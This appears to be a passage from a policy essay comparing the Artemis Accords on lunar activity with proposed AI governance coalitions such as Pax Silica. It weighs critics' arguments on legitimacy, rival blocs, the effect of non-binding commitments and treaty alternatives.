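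Helberg described the projects as "plurilateral, not multilateral", meaning a few countries with the right capabilities start each one and the rest don't have to take part. Singapore, for instance, can contribute its expertise in running ports. The partners begin with pilots, and the coalition expands the ones that work. He also expects partners to adopt strict safeguards against technology leaking to rivals.

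The case for Pax Silica is one for speed and learning by doing, but without a promise to take the results to a universal forum. Helberg presented the coalition as part of a plan to win the AI race and make American systems the global default, and he criticised the European Union for trying to export its regulations. He later compared Pax Silica to the Abraham Accords, which normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) quotes him as saying that "shared supply chains builds shared economic security".

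In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that such ties might last because they are hard to replace. A country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, cloud services and models would need decades to switch. That gives it a stronger reason to stay on good terms with its partners than ordinary trade would, since trade is easier to redirect. Fedasiuk concedes that the coalition could damage confidence in American leadership if its main projects never get built, or if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

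McBride and Thierer (2025) make the most direct case against global rules in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They argue that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means even within one country, so a worldwide definition is unlikely. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons programmes because the components are scarce, expensive or bulky. To check an AI treaty, they would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give. Authoritarian states could therefore sign and cheat, or stay out, while the United States complied and lost its lead. The most advanced systems would then be in the hands of the governments that the treaty's drafters trusted least.

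McBride and Thierer want the United States to stay ahead and to discuss safety with other countries without accepting binding limits, but they do not propose a coalition. Their argument supports soft law in one respect, since a government can drop a political commitment as soon as it finds a rival cheating. But it would still have to detect the cheating, and a non-binding agreement gives it no better access to a rival's models than a treaty would.

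In January 2025 they also considered many fears about AI overblown, so going without a treaty seemed to carry little risk. By June 2026 Amodei could point to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence that frontier systems already threatened critical infrastructure and national security.

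## The case against, and the evidence on each point in dispute

### Who may make the rules

Stephan Hobe, who directs the University of Cologne's institute for air and space law, attacked the Accords within weeks of the first signatures. Scientific American's *Do NASA’s Lunar Exploration Rules Violate Space Law?* quotes him as saying that the Americans were trying "to walk softly to legitimize their deviation from the Outer Space Treaty".

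In Hobe's account, a few countries that dislike the existing interpretation of the treaty write guidelines, collect signatures and start acting on them. The guidelines themselves cannot break the law because they do not claim to be law. But if enough states go along, the practice could become customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and believe they are legally required to. This would weaken the treaty without amending it. Hobe's main example is the safety zone, which he regards as a way of acquiring an area, something the treaty forbids.

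Frans von der Dunk, a space lawyer at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, thinks the problem is more political than legal. He thinks the list of signatories is meant to signal broad agreement with the American reading of the treaty.

But a signature does not prove that a state agrees with that reading. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy point out in *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* that Article I of the Outer Space Treaty protects "exploration and use", which critics distinguish from exploitation for profit. They think the treaty lets a mission extract ice for its own water or fuel, and that Australia and France appear to understand the Accords this narrowly. The United States goes further, holding that states and companies can own whatever they remove from the ground. Hobe is therefore right that the consensus may be partly illusory, but this disagreement also makes it harder for the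 American reading to become law.

Hobe also objects to how the Accords were drafted. In a later paper, quoted in *For All Mankind?* (2023), he likened them to a "unilaterally formulated text". The Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Space Cooperation Initiatives* (2024) describes them as jointly negotiated by the eight founding members. The disagreement is hard to settle without a public drafting record.

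The UN talks on space resources are better evidence on Hobe's prediction. McGill University's *After Artemis II* compares Section 10 of the Accords with the working group's draft principles of 28 April 2026 and finds nearly the same sentence on extraction and appropriation in both. The UN version adds, in brackets that mark disputed text, that extraction must fully comply with the principles. Wording from a coalition document thus reached a universal forum within six years, much as he feared.

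However, other states can attach conditions to it there. China has proposed that no state may permanently occupy a resource site or exclude others from neighbouring ground it is not using. Russia wants the group to consider a body modelled on the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. The coalition has strongly influenced the wording under discussion but has not settled its meaning.

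Tronchetti (2025), in *The emergence of political commitments related to space*, groups the Accords with other political commitments, such as national pledges not to test certain anti-satellite missiles. He raises the concern that they may be becoming an alternative regime that bypasses international law's universal reach and its dependence on each state's consent. For example, a coalition could define responsible behaviour by itself and then criticise outsiders for not following rules they never accepted.

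Saudi Arabia's exit from the Moon Agreement is the main case in which the Accords may have displaced a treaty. The country signed the Accords in July 2022 and gave notice of withdrawal from the Agreement on 5 January 2023. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes that no state had previously left any of the five UN space treaties. The two texts conflict in spirit, since the Moon Agreement can be read as requiring an international regime before mining starts, while signatories of the Accords plan to extract resources first and develop fuller rules from experience. The preamble to the Accords affirms the other four UN space treaties but omits the Moon Agreement.

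Listner concludes in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* that the Saudis saw the Agreement and the Accords as inconsistent and chose the one with better prospects. That is plausible, but the Saudi government gave no reason. Australia and Mexico belonged to the Moon Agreement when they signed the Accords, and neither had left it by 2024. Australia told COPUOS that it sees no conflict between the two.

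Pax Silica has few rules, so its critics focus on American power. They argue that partners will become dependent on American technology and then have to accept American terms. Even Ryan Fedasiuk, who supports the coalition, expects partners to find American technology very hard to replace. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have companies that make things the United States needs, which gives them much more to bargain with than a country that only buys.

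Another critic, Chavez, says Washington exempts itself from the restraint it asks of its partners. There is some support for this, since Washington approved H200 chip sales to China in the month Pax Silica began. The sales broke no promise, because the Pax Silica declaration leaves export decisions to each government. But a partner that Washington asks to give up its own sales to China could reasonably object.

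### Whether rivals join or organise their own bloc

Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy warn that bypassing COPUOS, the UN's space committee, could split space law into rival systems, and they think the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), led by China and Russia, seems to confirm the danger. The two countries published a partnership guide for the station in June 2021, eight months after the first states signed the Accords. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, had called a key part of the Artemis programme "too U.S.-centric". China's foreign ministry said that UN committees, rather than one country, should set the rules for space.

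The split between the US and China in space predates the Accords. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific approval. *Estonia joins Artemis Accords as moon-exploration coalition agrees to continue outreach efforts* reports that Pam Melroy, then NASA's deputy administrator, said China could sign the Accords "anytime", but that the two governments had never discussed it. If China did sign, it would take on the commitments while US law still blocked most of the practical cooperation that attracted Japan and Canada. The Accords probably deepened the division, but China had good reason to build its own programme anyway.

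Smaller states have not had to choose between the Accords and the Chinese-led ILRS. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) lists 13 countries in the ILRS, three of which have also signed the Accords: Senegal, Serbia and Thailand. All three joined the ILRS first. Payload reported that American officials have said they do not ask countries to pick a side. Mike Gold calls each ILRS member that signs the Accords "a special victory". The Stimson Center argued in 2023 that many countries prefer several space partners. South Africa, for example, has worked with NASA on lunar exploration and has also joined the ILRS.

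Serbia's decisions to join both the ILRS and the Accords show that a signature can reveal little about a state's view of the rules. When Serbia joined the ILRS, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told SpaceNews that the agreement gave it a tangible benefit in its relationship with China and reconfirmed its connection to Russia. Serbia signed the Accords in July 2026, the day before its first strategic dialogue with the United States.

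It is also unclear whether the two camps disagree about conduct on the Moon, because China and Russia have not published the ILRS principles. The Secure World Foundation expects the principles to resemble the Accords, since both programmes plan permanent bases and the use of lunar ice and minerals. Until the principles are public, outsiders cannot check whether the promises Senegal, Serbia and Thailand have made to both camps are compatible.

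On AI, China has presented its alternatives as universal. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China says this organization would help developing countries get access to AI, so it competes with Pax Silica for the same partners. China has no way to join Pax Silica, because the coalition is partly meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies.

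The United States and China have sometimes endorsed the same text, most readily when it requires very little of them. In February 2026 both supported the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a broad statement that relied on voluntary initiatives. That same month, neither signed the more specific principles on military AI at A Coruña.

### Whether non-binding text changes conduct

A sceptic would say that governments sign non-binding agreements because they can ignore them. Ely Sandler interviewed officials from several space agencies about the sustainability guidelines that COPUOS adopted by consensus in 2019. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) reports that the officials feel little legal obligation to follow the guidelines and decide whether to do so by weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

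The best evidence that the Accords have changed anything concerns notices of lunar missions. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states are already supposed to tell the UN Secretary-General about their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable", but they have rarely done so. The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026) counts just over sixty submissions in all. It attributes the low number partly to the lack of a standard format and to uncertainty about when to report and how much detail to give.

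Signatories of the Accords have worked on these problems. In October 2023 they agreed on a first set of facts to disclose about lunar surface missions. According to SpaceNews, these included launch and landing dates and how long a mission would last. A year later, NASA (2024) said that several space agencies had submitted mission data to the United Nations and that work on a shared database had progressed.

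Two American notices mention the Accords. The United Nations (2024) circulated the first, which covered NASA payloads launched in January and February of that year. The second, in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2025), covered Blue Ghost and IM-2, two commercial landers carrying NASA equipment. In both, the United States wrote that it was providing the information "consistent with discussions among signatories of the Artemis Accords" and with its treaty obligations.

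The 2025 notice was more useful to other operators because it came before either lander reached the Moon, although Blue Ghost had launched 12 days earlier. It gave Blue Ghost's landing area, its planned two weeks of work and its expected landing accuracy of four metres. For IM-2, which was due to drill about a metre into the ground, it referred readers to the company instead of giving the landing accuracy. An operator planning a nearby mission would have needed that figure to judge how far away to stay.

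Luxembourg sent a similar notice in April 2025 about a private rover that was to collect lunar soil for sale to NASA. According to the version the United Nations published, the rover would work within about 100 metres of its landing site. Most of the notice's headings match the American ones, which suggests a common template, but Luxembourg cited only the treaty and did not call the 100-metre area a safety zone.

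The International Institute of Space Law agrees that the Accords have encouraged states to share information about their lunar missions under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. The effect is modest, since the treaty already called for this information and the United States has long published the results of its civil missions.

No signatory is publicly known to have moved a landing site, delayed a launch or redesigned a mission because of the Accords. Lunar missions are still few and far apart, so the need to do so may not have arisen. The rules for such a situation are also unfinished. *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'* reports that, five years after the first signatures, signatories were still working out how to define safety zones and respond to emergencies. NASA reported that participants from 30 countries at a 2025 workshop did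 a tabletop exercise on operating in a complex environment.

Evidence from AI is similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month, so the deadline probably had some effect. As with the lunar notices, the companies had promised something that took little effort and that outsiders could easily check. Publishing a framework does not show that a company would hold back a profitable model when the framework called for it. The Political Declaration on military AI is harder to assess, because each government chooses what to disclose.

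### A dangerous model from outside the coalition

Suppose a company in a country that has joined none of the AI agreements trains a model that can break into hospital networks with little human help. It plans to release the model without outside testing. The company resembles state B in the lunar example, which had not signed the Accords and wanted to land beside another state's drill.

State B was still subject to the Outer Space Treaty, which requires due regard and consultation, makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and requires states to authorise and continuously supervise those companies. No worldwide treaty requires governments to license or supervise AI developers. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds only the states that join it. Other governments could invoke the general rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm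 others, but they would have to show what the company's government knew, and might have to do so after the attacks had begun.

Other states might also learn of a dangerous model too late. They can detect a rocket launch and photograph a landing site from lunar orbit, but a satellite image of a data centre shows only the building and its cooling equipment. It cannot show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop.

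Private companies also matter more in AI than in space. NASA pays for many of the commercial missions that carry its equipment, so it can write the principles of the Accords into its contracts. Leading AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so governments would have to legislate to impose similar terms. The Paris Call tries to solve this by letting companies sign for themselves, but a company can refuse, as Google and Meta did.

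The Accords' signatories have also had more time than an AI coalition would have. They took three years to agree on their first list of mission data, but the delay did little damage because NASA does not plan to land astronauts until 2028. AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so a testing format that took three years to agree on might no longer suit the models it was meant for.

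The largest difference is how much harm one outsider can do. If state B lands carelessly, its dust may wreck a neighbour's drill, but missions elsewhere on the Moon can carry on. The hospital-hacking model could be used to attack targets in every member country at once, and anyone who obtained a copy could keep using it after the company stopped. Precautions taken by 78 governments would do little to protect them if a 79th allowed the model's release.

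A coalition could still put pressure on the company through its chip supply. Pax Silica's members could refuse to sell advanced chips to developers that do not test their models. The declaration has no such condition, so members would first have to add one, then apply it before the company had bought the chips it needed. This might work against a company in a small country with no other supplier, but it would work less well against Chinese developers, who can buy from domestic chipmakers.

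The Accords are a better guide for the parts of AI policy that a country outside the agreement cannot easily undermine. If ten countries agree on a format for reporting AI incidents, they can learn from each other's reports even if an eleventh sends none. But if the ten agree to delay releasing dangerous models, the delay could fail as soon as the eleventh releases one.

### What critics would do instead

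Sandler proposes making the Outer Space Treaty itself easier to develop through a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the treaty's members like the annual climate conferences. The members could adopt interpretations by consensus, for example on what "due regard" requires of a satellite operator at the end of a mission. Under the Vienna Convention, such a decision can count as a "subsequent agreement" on what the treaty means, so states would not need to ratify a new text. In a 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference may have this status.

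The conference would start with subjects on which states largely agree, such as debris and notification, and take up mining and safety zones later. To create it, a majority of the Outer Space Treaty's more than 110 parties would have to accept an amendment, which would bind only those that accepted it. Sandler concedes that the process could be slow and that a state with no space programme could block a decision for unrelated reasons. He still prefers a conference to voluntary texts that leave out major space powers. AI has no equivalent treaty for a conference to interpret, so governments would first have to negotiate one.

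On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A UN framework would give China and smaller states a part in writing the rules, which answers Hobe's complaint about the Accords. But a text that every government can accept may be late or weak, the same problem that led the Americans to avoid COPUOS.

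Space law has a precedent for starting with a non-binding agreement that includes the main rival. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated. Four years later, the declaration became the basis of the Outer Space Treaty, which repeats some of its provisions word for word.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, also proposes a coalition led by the two leading rivals, the United States and China. Under its 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would limit the computation used to train AI and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the two governments do not trust each other, they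 would track advanced chips and verify what the chips were used for.

MIRI's plan deals more directly than the others with a company in a non-member state. The company's government would come under pressure to join, and members could take protective action against a state that pursued superintelligence anyway. Such action could start a conflict, particularly if the evidence of a hidden project was uncertain. Verification would become harder if developers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips. MIRI acknowledges that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that governments do not yet have the political will to make it.
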